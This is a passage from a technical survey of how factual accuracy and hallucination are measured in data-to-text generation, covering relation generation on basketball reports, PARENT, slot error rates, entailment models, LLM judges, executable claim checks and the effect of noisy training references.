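| Content selection precision | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| Content selection recall | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| Content ordering | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 6.8 | 14.5 |

The network's BLEU score is more than twice the template's, but over a quarter of the facts extracted from the network's reports were wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the template. The template's low BLEU score does reflect its repetitive writing, since it describes six players in six identically built sentences. But choosing between these systems by BLEU would have meant picking the far less accurate one. BLEU was a better guide among the networks, where the one with the highest relation precision also had the highest BLEU.

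The template's 99.3% overstates its accuracy. Its fixed last sentence, about the next opponents, is nearly always false, but the extractor does not pick up the claim because none of the 39 record types covers future games. Human-written reports scored only 92% on the development data, presumably partly because the classifier makes mistakes, so a system that scores 95% is not necessarily more accurate than a journalist.

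To test the scores, Wiseman and colleagues showed crowd workers sentences from reports on 20 games, along with the statistics, and asked them to count the supported and contradicted facts. Supported facts made up 42% of the total for the least accurate of four networks and 67% or 68% for the best two. The networks' relation precision ranged from 48% to 69%, in nearly the same order. This is encouraging, but the raters' counts were rough. They found 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence in the human-written reports, which would mean seven errors per report even if reports had only ten sentences. Thomson and colleagues' trained annotators found about 1.6 errors per human-written report, not counting uncheckable statements.

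A second group of ratings did not support the content ordering metric. Raters used a seven-point scale to judge how natural the order of facts was in 30 summaries. Their scores showed no statistically significant differences among the systems or between the systems and the human writers.

### Errors that the extractor misses

A better test is whether relation generation finds the errors that careful annotators find. Thomson and Reiter ran an extended version, which also covered weekdays and next opponents, on 21 generated reports in which their annotators had marked 418 errors. It found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. It cannot detect any other kind of error, so it found only about a quarter of all the marked errors. The annotators had marked only 57% of the number errors it flagged and 76% of the name errors, and the rest were false alarms.

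Many of the missed errors concern facts that follow from the data but are not listed in the table. One report had the Toronto Raptors "out-scoring the Heat 64-52 in the first half alone". The table lists points per quarter, so checking this claim requires adding two quarters for each team, but the extractor only looks up single records. A "double-double", where a player reaches ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, also has to be worked out from several records. The networks almost always used this term incorrectly. Another report credited Hassan Whiteside with 37 points over two games when he had scored 33, and the table had no data for the earlier game.

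Relation precision is the proportion of correct facts among those the extractor recognises, so papers could report scores above 90% even though the networks that Thomson and Reiter audited made 15 to 21 errors per report. If a network writes ten correct point totals and ten false claims about momentum, the extractor may recognise only the point totals, and precision would be 100%.

More elaborate programs do better. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, describe a competition to find the errors that annotators had marked in 30 basketball reports. The best automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used rules to write simple sentences stating the facts that follow from the game data. For each sentence in a report, it selected the most similar of these, and a language model compared them with the report's sentence and flagged errors. It found 69%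 of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. It did well on numbers and names, found about half of the wrong words, and found no context errors because it checked each sentence separately.

Of the 622 errors, 84 were missed by every automatic entry. Only 27 of these were simple, such as statistics credited to the wrong player. Another 26 involved comparisons, such as the claim that the Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Fourteen involved phrases like "the only other Net to reach double figures", which a program can check only by finding every Nets player with at least ten points and seeing which ones the report has already mentioned. Thomson and Reiter warn that complex errors like these could make up a larger share as generators stop making simple ones. An entry from Laval University did clearly better with human help. A program highlighted suspicious words and one person then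 marked the errors, finding 84% of all 622.

### PARENT: overlap with both the reference and the table

The extraction method needs a trained extractor for every new subject, and it works best when all tables have the same layout. The tables in Wikipedia biographies vary much more. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) introduced PARENT ("precision and recall of entailed n-grams from the table"), which keeps the simple word counts of BLEU but compares the output with the table as well as the reference.

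The table was included because the references in WikiBio are poor. Three crowd workers judged each reference for a sample of 1,100 tables, and by majority vote 62% of the references mentioned something a reader could not infer from the table. The workers agreed only moderately on what could reasonably be inferred (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentage is uncertain. But in a separate comparison, workers preferred the best network's sentences to the references, which measures like BLEU treat as perfect.

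One of these references describes the musician Michael Dahlquist as "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The table gives his birthplace as Seattle, Washington, and his occupation as drummer, but does not list a band. A faithful generator uses only the table, so it should not lose marks for leaving out Silkworm.

PARENT starts with a weight $w(g)$, which estimates how likely it is that the table supports a word or word sequence $g$. In the simplest version, $w(g)$ is the share of the words in $g$ that appear anywhere in the table. Entailed precision for sequences of length $n$ is

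$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G_n} \left[\Pr(g \in R_n) + \Pr(g \notin R_n)\, w(g)\right] \#_G(g)}{\sum_{g \in G_n} \#_G(g)}$$

where $G_n$ and $R_n$ are the $n$-word sequences of the generated text and the reference, and $\#_G(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the generated text. A sequence gets full credit if it is in the reference, and otherwise gets credit to the extent that its words are in the table.

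Recall has two parts. The first compares the output with the reference, but gives each sequence the weight $w(g)$, so that words like "Silkworm" drop out:

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g \in R_n} \#_{G,R}(g)\, w(g)}{\sum_{g \in R_n} \#_R(g)\, w(g)}$$

Here $\#_{G,R}(g)$ is the smaller of the counts of $g$ in the two texts. The second part measures how much of each of the table's $K$ values appears in the output. For a value $r_k$ of $|r_k|$ words, it uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both:

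$$E_r(T) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{LCS}(r_k, G)}{|r_k|}$$

A geometric average combines the two parts, $E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda} E_r(T)^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the table. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

A shortened version of the example shows the effect. The table has three values: "Dahlquist" for the name, "Seattle Washington" for the birthplace and "drummer" for the occupation. The reference is "Dahlquist was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation sets $\lambda$ to one half and uses only single words, whereas the real measure averages over word sequences of length one to four.

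- Faithful output: "Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle Washington". Five of the seven words are in the reference, and "Washington" is in the table, so the entailed precision is 6/7. The only words in the reference that the table supports are "Dahlquist", "drummer" and "Seattle". The output contains all three, so the recall against the reference is 1. It also contains all three table values, so the recall against the table is 1. The final score is 0.92.
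- False output: "Dahlquist was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead". Seven of the ten words are in the reference, and the table supports none of the others, so the precision is 7/10. The output contains two of the three supported words and two of the three table values, so both recalls are 2/3. The final score is 0.68.

Plain word overlap with the reference, again as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would give the faithful sentence 0.63 and the false one 0.74. Dhingra and colleagues scored the full sentences, which also contain Dahlquist's first name and dates. BLEU shows the same reversal, with 0.73 for the faithful sentence and 0.79 for the false one. PARENT ranks them correctly, at 0.84 and 0.76, but still gives a fairly high score to a sentence that wrongly places Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead.

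Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 comparisons between pairs of texts to find out how well PARENT matches human preferences. They then correlated each measure with the resulting rankings, first of four very different systems and then of thirteen settings of the same network.

| Measure | Four different systems | Thirteen settings of one network |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | -0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
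| Content selection | 0.74 | -0.60 |
| Relation generation precision | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| PARENT (word overlap) | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Because ROUGE's correlations were negative, a developer who used it to tune this network would have tended to choose the settings that people liked less. PARENT did much better, although relation generation did about as well in the second comparison. These correlations do not measure faithfulness alone, because the workers also considered how natural and informative each sentence was. PARENT is also unreliable for single sentences. It correctly predicted which of two texts a worker would prefer about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for chance.

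Its main weakness as a check on faithfulness is that $w(g)$ ignores which words belong together. Dahlquist died in Skokie, Illinois, so "Skokie" and "Illinois" are both in the table, and the false "born in Skokie, Illinois" gets the same credit from the table as the correct "born in Seattle, Washington". The word-overlap version also gives no credit for paraphrases. Dhingra and colleagues also offer a version that learns from the training data which words tend to accompany which table entries, and it did better on WebNLG, where the texts paraphrase more. A trained entailment model, such as the one Dušek and Kasner use, can consider the meaning of the whole sentence.

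PARENT also gives full credit for any wording in the reference, even if the table does not support it. Dhingra and colleagues argue that a system is unlikely to invent the same extra detail as the reference writer. This argument is convincing for "Silkworm", but less so for a common guess such as "American".

### Counting slots

Short texts about a fixed set of attributes allow a more direct check. E2E inputs have at most eight attributes, so a program can look for each one and compare what it finds with the input. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, define the slot error rate as

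$$\text{SER} = \frac{\#\text{added} + \#\text{missing} + \#\text{wrong value}}{\#\text{slots}}$$

One of their examples is a café called Cotto. The input has seven slots: its name, its type (coffee shop), its food (English), its price range (less than £20), its customer rating (low), its area (riverside) and a nearby landmark (The Portland Arms). One human writer wrote "Cotto is a coffee shop that serves English food in the city centre", and also said that it was near the Portland Arms and had a low rating. The writer added no extra slots, left out the price and got the area wrong, so the slot error rate is (0 + 1 + 1)/7 = 2/7, or about 29%.

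Another writer described Cotto as "a cheap coffee shop with one-star located near The Portland Arms". This text leaves out the food and the area, so it also scores 2/7, but only the first text gives the wrong area. Readers can tell little about hallucination from the total unless the paper also reports added, missing and wrong slots separately, as Dušek and colleagues do.

The slot error rate shows changes that BLEU misses. When Dušek and colleagues corrected the E2E training data, the slot error rate of one network fell from 4.27% to 0.12% on the original test set, but its BLEU score barely changed, from 66.4 to 66.2.

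Their program finds slots with regular expressions, patterns that match certain strings of text. A pattern for the price slot, for example, has to cover "cheap" as well as "less than £20". Someone has to think of these variants in advance, and people vary their wording a great deal. A third text about Cotto gave "a price range of £20", and the program marked the price as missing. Dušek and colleagues checked its results on 200 human-written texts and found at least one mistake in 39 of them, with 4.2% of all slots wrong. On 400 texts from neural networks, it made only two mistakes. The networks tend to use common phrasings, so their output is easier to check than human writing.

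Juraska and Walker (2021) had similar success with rules. In *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, they spent dozens of hours writing a slot checker for E2E, ViGGO (texts about video games) and MultiWOZ (dialogues covering seven domains). Human annotators confirmed 100% of the errors it reported on E2E, 97% on ViGGO and 95% on MultiWOZ. To look for errors it had missed, the researchers also marked samples of 63 to 290 texts per dataset by hand. The error rates they found were close to the checker's, but the samples were small. On ViGGO, the human estimate was 2.2%, plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, and the checker's was 2.8%.

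These results make slot checkers the most accurate of the measures so far, but they cover a narrow range of errors. Juraska and Walker counted missing, incorrect and repeated slots but not added ones, so their rate isn't interchangeable with Dušek and colleagues' rate. Neither checker has patterns for content outside the slot list. E2E has no slot for individual dishes, so the invented Tuscan beef at The Cambridge Blue would not count as an error, and neither would an invented garden or famous chef.

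Slot checkers also depend on a small, fixed vocabulary of facts. A rule can match most ways of saying that a restaurant is cheap, but it is much harder to write rules for everything a journalist might say about 628 basketball records.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic measures, and BLEU and ROUGE remained among the main ones, usually alongside newer measures. Most of the papers are about dialogue, translation, summarisation or question answering, so these figures describe text generation in general. BLEU often appears in papers that also assess fluency, coherence or relevance, but authors rarely state what it is meant to measure. In a hand-checked sample of 50 papers,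 at most 36% of the mentions of automatic measures named a specific quality.

PARENT never became nearly as common as BLEU. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) counted 95 uses of BLEU and 6 of PARENT in 110 papers from 2023.

Researchers still use Wiseman and colleagues' three scores to compare systems that write sports reports. *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation* (2025) reports them for pretrained networks on RotoWire-FG, a larger and cleaner version of the basketball data. Chiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply them in *Tree-of-Text* to reports that GPT-4o mini wrote under seven prompting methods. One of these is their own method, which splits the tables into smaller ones before writing. They had too few badminton reports to train an extractor, so they prompted a language model to extract the facts.

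On RotoWire-FG, relation precision no longer separates these methods well, with all seven scoring between 93.5% and 95.1%. Human raters saw larger differences in a sample of ten games. They counted 2.11 contradicted facts per report when the model reasoned step by step before writing, and 0.44 with Chiang and colleagues' method, the same as for the human-written reports. The raters must have counted facts more coarsely than the extractor, since they found about 12 facts in reports from which it extracted 49 records. Even so, a nearly fivefold difference in the errors readers notice would be hard to predict from a gap of 1.6 percentage points in relation precision.

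*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) also extracts claims and looks them up, but in explanations of Formula 1 strategy, such as why a driver changed tyres on a certain lap. A language model extracts claims about pit stops, tyres and positions, and a program checks them against the race data. The program can also list the facts that a good explanation should cover, so it measures recall as well as precision. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models (0.89) but stated only 46% of the relevant facts, and it ranked last on the two measures combined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision (0.82) but stated 84% of the facts and ranked first.

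The reversal was less pronounced in English, where the two models with the highest precision also had the two best combined scores. But a generator can get a perfect score on any measure of precision, including relation generation, by stating only one correct fact. Wiseman and colleagues reported the number of extracted records next to the precision, which at least shows when a generator says very little.

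Language models are more flexible extractors than the classifiers of 2017, but they add their own errors. When Santillana replaced the extractor with one from a different model family, the ranking of the systems stayed the same, and the scores of individual explanations correlated at 0.82. That correlation was only 0.50 when hand-written patterns replaced the extractor. The scores correlated at 0.55 with those of an LLM judge, but Santillana has not yet compared them with human marking.

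## Measuring accuracy with entailment models, LLM judges and executable checks

Slot patterns and fact extractors only find the kinds of facts their makers listed in advance. Three newer methods can check almost any statement. An entailment model predicts whether the text follows from the data. An LLM judge compares the text with the data and marks the errors. An executable check turns each statement into a short program that runs on the table.

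### Testing entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). These models learn from pairs of ordinary sentences, so structured data must be turned into sentences first. Dušek and Kasner use simple templates for specific types of fact. For example, the triple (Blue Spice, area, riverside) becomes "Blue Spice is located in the riverside". For types without a template, they use a general one, which produces clumsier sentences like "The area of Blue Spice is riverside".

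Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be the facts written in this way, $F$ all of them joined together, and $t$ the generated text. To look for hallucinations, the program takes $F$ as the premise and $t$ as the hypothesis. To look for omissions, it takes $t$ as the premise and tries each $f_i$ as the hypothesis. A test fails unless entailment is the likeliest of the three outcomes. If $P_E(a, b)$ is the probability that $b$ follows from $a$, the program's confidence in the text is its weakest result:

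$$\min\{P_E(F, t),\; P_E(t, f_1),\; \dots,\; P_E(t, f_n)\}$$

These are the results for the sentence "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area", written from two facts about a riverside pub.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | expressed |
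| Both facts | The text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | hallucination |

All three verdicts are right, and the confidence is 0.04. In both failures, however, the model gives "contradiction" a much higher probability than "neutral", which would be the correct label because a place that welcomes children can still be a pub. This does no harm here because the test only checks whether entailment has the highest probability, but it means the method can't reliably separate contradictions from unsupported additions.

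The method also locates omissions more precisely than hallucinations. It tests for each fact separately, so a failed test identifies the missing fact. It checks for hallucinations with a single test of the whole text, which doesn't show which words are wrong.

### Agreement with slot checkers and with people

Dušek and Kasner ran the method on 13,230 restaurant descriptions from the 21 main entries in a competition on E2E. It agreed with a hand-written slot checker in 93.3% of cases on whether a text contained an error. In a sample of 100 disagreements, they sided with the entailment model 45 times and with the slot checker 34 times. For example, the slot checker had no pattern for "for all the family", so it wrongly reported a missing slot. It also failed to flag the words "beautiful" and "reasonably liked" in a description of a restaurant called Giraffe, although nothing in the data supports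 them.

The entailment model did worse than the slot checker when both were compared with expert marks on 400 texts from neural networks. The published rates imply that 38 of these texts contained errors. The entailment model found 36 of them and raised 7 false alarms, while the slot checker found all 38 and raised 2. On 200 human-written descriptions, the entailment model was correct on about 70% and the slot checker on 88.5%. Patterns therefore still work better for a small, fixed set of attributes, if somebody has the time to write them.

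The results depend heavily on the templates. E2E needed only eight, which Dušek and Kasner wrote by hand. Replacing them with the general template raised false alarms on the 400 texts from 7 to 66.

On WebNLG, Dušek and Kasner took their templates from the training data and compared the results with crowd workers' ratings of 2,230 texts. Agreement was lower, at a little over 75%. One template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", which doesn't make clear that Aenir is a book, so the entailment model rejected the correct sentence "aenir is written in english". Some disagreements arose because the crowd workers tended to mark down texts that were accurate but clumsy. Dušek and Kasner judged the crowd workers right in 51 of 100 disagreements and the model right in 42. The method's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than reported, though the researchers were assessing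 their own work.

### When BLEU rises and entailment falls

An entailment test checks text against the data, not the reference, so it can show whether a model that imitates the references more closely also stays closer to the data. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, found a case where closer imitation did not bring the text closer to the data. They tested several models, mainly LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model, on 500 ToTTo tables. Unlike most language models, which write from left to right, a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, so a word near the start can depend on a later one.

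Each prompt contained zero to ten demonstrations, which were similar tables with their human-written references. Merimi and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of LLaDA on ToTTo using QLoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. The entailment score is the average probability that the text follows from the table.

| Demonstrations | LLaDA: BLEU | LLaDA: entailment | Fine-tuned: BLEU | Fine-tuned: entailment |
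|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 0.781 | 12.09 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 0.623 | 24.15 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 21.83 | 0.615 | 23.28 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 0.516 | 23.91 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 20.73 | 0.565 | 21.99 | 0.552 |

When LLaDA was given five demonstrations instead of none, its BLEU score rose from 11.3 to 22.0, while its entailment score fell from 0.78 to 0.52. The highest BLEU score in the study, 24.15, came with one of the lower entailment scores.

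One test table suggests a reason. It gives a year (2016), a film (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn). The reference says that Alma Jodorowsky played Evelyn, but her name is not in the input. Merimi and colleagues had kept only the highlighted cells, so the name presumably came from the title of the Wikipedia page. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams starred as Evelyn, and the fine-tuned copy named Colin Hanks. If the demonstrations contain references like this one, a model that follows their pattern has to start the sentence with some actor's name. The rest of the sentence then matches the reference well and gets a good BLEU score. This explanation fits the examples, but the study did not test it.

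Merimi and colleagues checked only 30 outputs per model by hand, all generated with three demonstrations, and judged 47% of LLaDA's texts faithful against 27% for the fine-tuned copy. That is 14 texts against 8, a gap that could easily be chance. They did not hand-check any texts that LLaDA wrote without demonstrations, so the evidence for the fall from 0.78 comes from the entailment model alone. They also did not measure omissions. A text that only repeats one cell is easy to entail, so some of the high score without demonstrations may come from texts that contain little information.

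The entailment scale is also hard to interpret, because an average of about 0.30 can apparently mean that none of the text is faithful. With three demonstrations, two small older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, averaged about 0.30, yet the hand check found no faithful text from either. The hand check is also flawed, since its four categories account for only 64% of GPT-Neo's outputs.

The confusion between contradictions and additions appears here too. For a table about the Indian film *Irupatham Noottandu* that lists no actor, both versions of LLaDA named a wrong one. The entailment model gave a probability of contradiction above 0.999, although the table doesn't rule out any actor. Contradiction rates from entailment models are therefore likely to include many unsupported additions.

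Finally, the models were small enough to run on a laptop's graphics card, and Merimi and colleagues warn against extending the results to diffusion models in general. The study still shows that BLEU and an entailment score can move in opposite directions within one model.

### LLM judges that mark the errors

An LLM judge can mark which words in a text are wrong. In their QUINTD study, Kasner and Dušek gave GPT-4 the data, the generated text, definitions of the four error categories and a worked example. They told it to list each error by quoting the faulty words, giving a reason and naming a category. A program then highlighted the quoted words in the text, so the result looked like a human annotator's work.

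Searching a text for the errors that a judge has quoted can miss some of them. *LEMON* (2026), a study of how to detect hallucinations from a model's internal signals, uses a judge to label some of its data. Its program discards any quotation that doesn't exactly match the text, so an error isn't counted if the judge corrects a spelling mistake while quoting it. A short quotation such as "18 points" may also occur more than once in a game report, and the program then needs a way to identify which occurrence the judge flagged.

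Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its marks with people's. Kasner and Dušek found correlations between GPT-4 and their crowd workers of 0.26 for individual words, 0.52 for the number of errors per text and 0.93 for averages across a task. Two crowd workers agreed with each other more closely than this on individual words (0.36) but less closely on the averages (0.85). GPT-4 could therefore replace a second crowd worker for comparing sets of texts, though it was somewhat worse at locating errors. In 2025, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues tested newer models and again found moderate agreement with crowd workers and a similar rate of mistakes. Many of the human marks were doubtful, so matching them is a modest standard.

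Agreement between human annotators limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them, and more careful annotators raise that limit. Niu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, hired people with degrees in English, communications or similar fields to mark hallucinations in language-model responses. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and they agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on the marked spans. So even with good annotators, a judge that disagrees with a person about one span in five may be doing as well as another person would.

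*LEMON* used the same collection, which includes descriptions of structured records with customer reviews attached. In a small sample of the judge's marks, the most common mistake was flagging correct text, particularly in question answering and data-to-text generation, and clear misses were rare.

Over-flagging distorts comparisons between good systems more than between bad ones. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.3 phrases per text. A system that makes 3 errors per text then appears to make 3.3, only slightly more, but a system that makes 0.1 appears to make 0.4, four times the true rate. As generators improve, the judge's mistakes become a larger share of the errors counted. The choice of judge can also change the apparent size of an effect. In one experiment from 2026, a poor choice exaggerated it three to four times.

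People can filter out the false alarms. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model proposed errors in texts that people had already examined, and expert annotators accepted or rejected each proposal. Some of the model's extra proposals were right, because the earlier human explanations had often left errors out. The experts could not decide some cases. Two annotators independently checked 150 examples and agreed on 88% of them (Cohen's kappa of 0.73). People may find it easier to judge a proposed error than to search for one. The best entry in Thomson and Reiter's basketball competition divided the work in a similar way.

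### People and models apply the logical grid

Marking by category works only if annotators can apply the categories. Calò, Mahamood and colleagues (2026), including Van Deemter, tested this for his grid in *A Logic-Based Approach to Hallucinations in Data-to-Text NLG*. They asked human annotators and language models to sort texts from two data-to-text domains into the grid's seven categories. One domain was putting logical formulas into words, where "follows from" has an exact definition.

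Calò and colleagues conclude that people and models can apply the grid, but results varied considerably between domains, and human judgments differed from the models'. Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026), gives a more negative assessment of people's performance, describing their accuracy as "low to modest" depending on the domain. It describes the models as more promising and suggests that they could make this kind of analysis possible on a large scale.

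This complicates treating human annotations as the correct answer. An annotator can easily notice that a restaurant isn't Norwegian, but applying the grid also requires asking whether the input follows from the text, and then whether the two merely differ or contradict each other. People rarely reason this way when they read, so their mistakes are unsurprising. If a model and a person disagree about a category, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

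Poor reporting makes the problem worse. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 studies in which people assessed hallucinations. The studies defined hallucination inconsistently, and many didn't report the annotators' instructions, their backgrounds or how much they agreed. When an LLM judge closely matches such annotations, we may not know what standard it has met.

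### Running a claim as a program

Some statements have exact truth conditions, and a computer can simply work them out. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, built a method called STAT-TO-TEXT around claims with words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". Each claim concerns two sets. In "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200", the first set, $R$, contains the patients over 60, and the second, $S$, contains the patients with cholesterol above 200. The claim is true if more than half of $R$ is also in $S$:

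$$\text{most}(R, S) \iff |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

"All" requires every member of $R$ to be in $S$, "some" requires at least one, and "no" requires none.

The test has four steps.

1. GPT-5.5 invents 100 tables on subjects such as health, sport and farming, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Since the tables are new, no model can have seen them in training.
2. The model under test reads a table and writes 20 claims about it.
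3. The same model receives its claims and the column headings, but not the values in the table, and writes a Python function to test each claim.
4. The computer runs the functions on the full table and records whether each claim is true.

The claim about cholesterol comes from one of these runs. The table lists six patients over 60, with cholesterol levels of 223, 198, 245, 179, 178 and 233. Three are above 200, which is exactly half, so the program correctly rejects "most". The error is easy to overlook, and everything mentioned in the sentence appears in the table.

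Eida and colleagues tested four open models, then checked the claims on 30 tables per model by hand, or 600 claims for each model. The last two columns count the program's mistakes on those 600 claims. The split between models follows from the percentages Eida and colleagues report.

| Model | Claims that mention only table content | True according to the program (all completed tables) | True according to people (30 tables) | True claims the program rejected | False claims the program accepted |
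|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48.7% | 56.3% | 90 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71.3% | 75.3% | 46 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.5% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 14 | 1 |

Llama 3.1 8B never mentioned a column, category or value from outside the table, so a check for invented names and values would have given it a perfect score. But the program counted only 48.7% of its claims as true, because the model had combined real content into false statements, much as the basketball networks did.

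True claims can still be useless. GPT-OSS 120B wrote that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 70 have arthritis, which is correct because there is only one such patient. The prompt had told the models to avoid conditions that apply to just one or two people. A model can improve its accuracy by writing claims like this, so the percentage of true claims doesn't measure whether a reader would learn anything.

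### When one model writes both the claim and the check

A model that writes both a claim and the function that checks it may make the same mistake in both. If it treats "most" as "at least half", it may claim that most patients over 60 have high cholesterol and then write a function that accepts three out of six. The function would run without error and mark the false claim as true. Eida and colleagues hide the table's values in the third step, which stops the model from fitting the function to the answer but doesn't correct its misunderstanding of the word.

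In practice, most of the mistakes were rejections of true claims, which made up 172 of the 211 cases in which people and programs disagreed. Llama 3.1 8B's functions were especially unreliable. One was meant to test whether at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertiliser, but it reported a farm that used 611 kg as a violation. Another tested "all" instead of "most" and rejected the claim that most employees had a rating of 4.0 or higher because one had 3.8. A third found that all 15 players in a table were guards, centres or forwards, but listed all 15 as counterexamples. In at least eight cases, the program reported no violations but still returned "false".

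Eida and colleagues therefore treat the program's scores as lower bounds on the true accuracy. The bound holds for the averages in their sample but not for individual claims. Llama 3.1 8B's programs approved 280 of the 600 claims, and 32 of those (about 11%) were false.

The arrangement also biases the comparison between models, because a weak model loses points for both its false claims and its faulty functions. In the hand-checked sample, the gap between the weakest and strongest models was 48 percentage points when programs checked the claims and 40 when people did. The models ranked in the same order either way, but having one strong model write every check would have been fairer. It would also make the same misunderstanding less likely to affect both a claim and its check when the claim comes from another model.

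The final count excludes tables for which the model failed to finish its claims or its program didn't run. GPT-OSS 20B completed only 78 of the 100 tables. If the missing ones were harder than average, its 87.3% figure is too high.

### Cost, arithmetic, vagueness and bias

Checking a text about eight facts takes nine short runs of an entailment model, which is tiny by current standards, and no human work once the templates are written. An LLM judge needs a longer prompt and more computing power, but its scores still cost far less than the fifty cents per text paid for quick crowd work. Nearly all the effort in an executable check goes into writing the code. Running it takes almost no computation, and anyone can rerun it and get the same result. They can also read the function to see why a claim failed, which an entailment probability doesn't show.

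Executable checks are the natural choice for arithmetic. An entailment model has no separate step for calculation, so to accept "won by eight" from scores of 103 and 95, it has to get the subtraction right by itself. In *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, Onderková and Dušek regard both trained measures and LLM judges as unreliable on inferences, and propose translating statements into formal logic so that people can inspect the check. Calculating such facts beforehand, as the best automatic entry in the basketball competition did, partly solves the problem for the other methods if someone can predict which calculations the texts will need.

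A program is only as good as the translation from words to code. "More than half" is easy to translate, but "a strong first half" requires whoever writes the function to choose a threshold, and a different choice may reverse the verdict. The threshold may be arbitrary, but every method needs one, and code at least makes it visible. An entailment model that rejects "cheap" for a price under £20 also applies a threshold, but nobody can look it up or change it. Still, for a text full of words such as "dominant" and "struggled", an LLM judge is more practical because it can consider the context and explain its verdict.

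Reiter (2025) argues in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that anyone who cares about actual readers has to accommodate the messiness of the real world. That favours LLM judges over strict logical tests, but a judge's view of what a reader would think is difficult to validate, since human experts on the same team agreed about "misleading" statements no better than chance.

The three methods have different biases, which is a reason to combine them. An entailment model depends on how the templates word the facts, and an LLM judge may favour text generated by its own family of models. An executable check can miss an error when the code repeats the misunderstanding behind the claim. If an entailment model and a judge from another family both reject a sentence, a false alarm is probably less likely than with either alone. They may still make the same mistakes, because both learned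 from human-written text.

Human marks are unreliable too, which makes it hard to tell how accurate an automatic checker is. Thomson and colleagues used planted errors with their annotators, and the same test works for a program. If a tester changes 46 points to 59, the new figure is known to be wrong without a vote. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test can't replace a comparison with careful annotators. But it measures how many known errors a checker misses, and the unaltered texts, once someone has verified them, show how often it raises false alarms.

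## Experiments on errors in the training texts

A network trained on divergent references, which add to their input or leave things out, may learn to do the same. To find out how much of the problem comes from the references, researchers have corrected the training data and retrained the same networks.

### How a minority of bad references affects the output

Training makes the references as probable as possible. Suppose ten people describe a restaurant from the same data, and two of them add that children are welcome, which the data do not mention. Let $q$ be the total probability that the network gives to texts with this addition. The part of the training score that depends on $q$ is

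$$2 \log q + 8 \log (1 - q)$$

The score is highest where $2/q = 8/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.2$. The best-fitting network therefore gives the addition a probability of one fifth, the same as its share in the references. A more faithful network with $q = 0.01$ would get a worse score (-9.3 instead of -5.0, using natural logarithms).

If the program then draws its text at random from these probabilities, one description in five will say that children are welcome. With five such details, each appearing independently in a fifth of the references, about 67% of the texts ($1 - 0.8^5$) will contain at least one addition.

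Li and colleagues treat picking the likeliest text as the goal of generation. Depending on how the references are worded, this method can remove a minority error completely or repeat it every time, because it selects the most probable exact wording. If the eight faithful references are all worded differently and the other two are identical, each faithful wording gets 10% of the probability and the repeated one gets 20%. Every description of this restaurant will then say that children are welcome, even though 80% of the probability is on faithful texts.

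### Correcting the E2E data

Dušek and colleagues tested the effect of such errors using E2E, where their slot checker found an error rate of 17.69% in the original training set. They kept the human-written texts and changed the inputs to match, because a program can do this automatically. The text about the café Cotto put it in the city centre and left out its price, so the program changed the area in the input and deleted the price.

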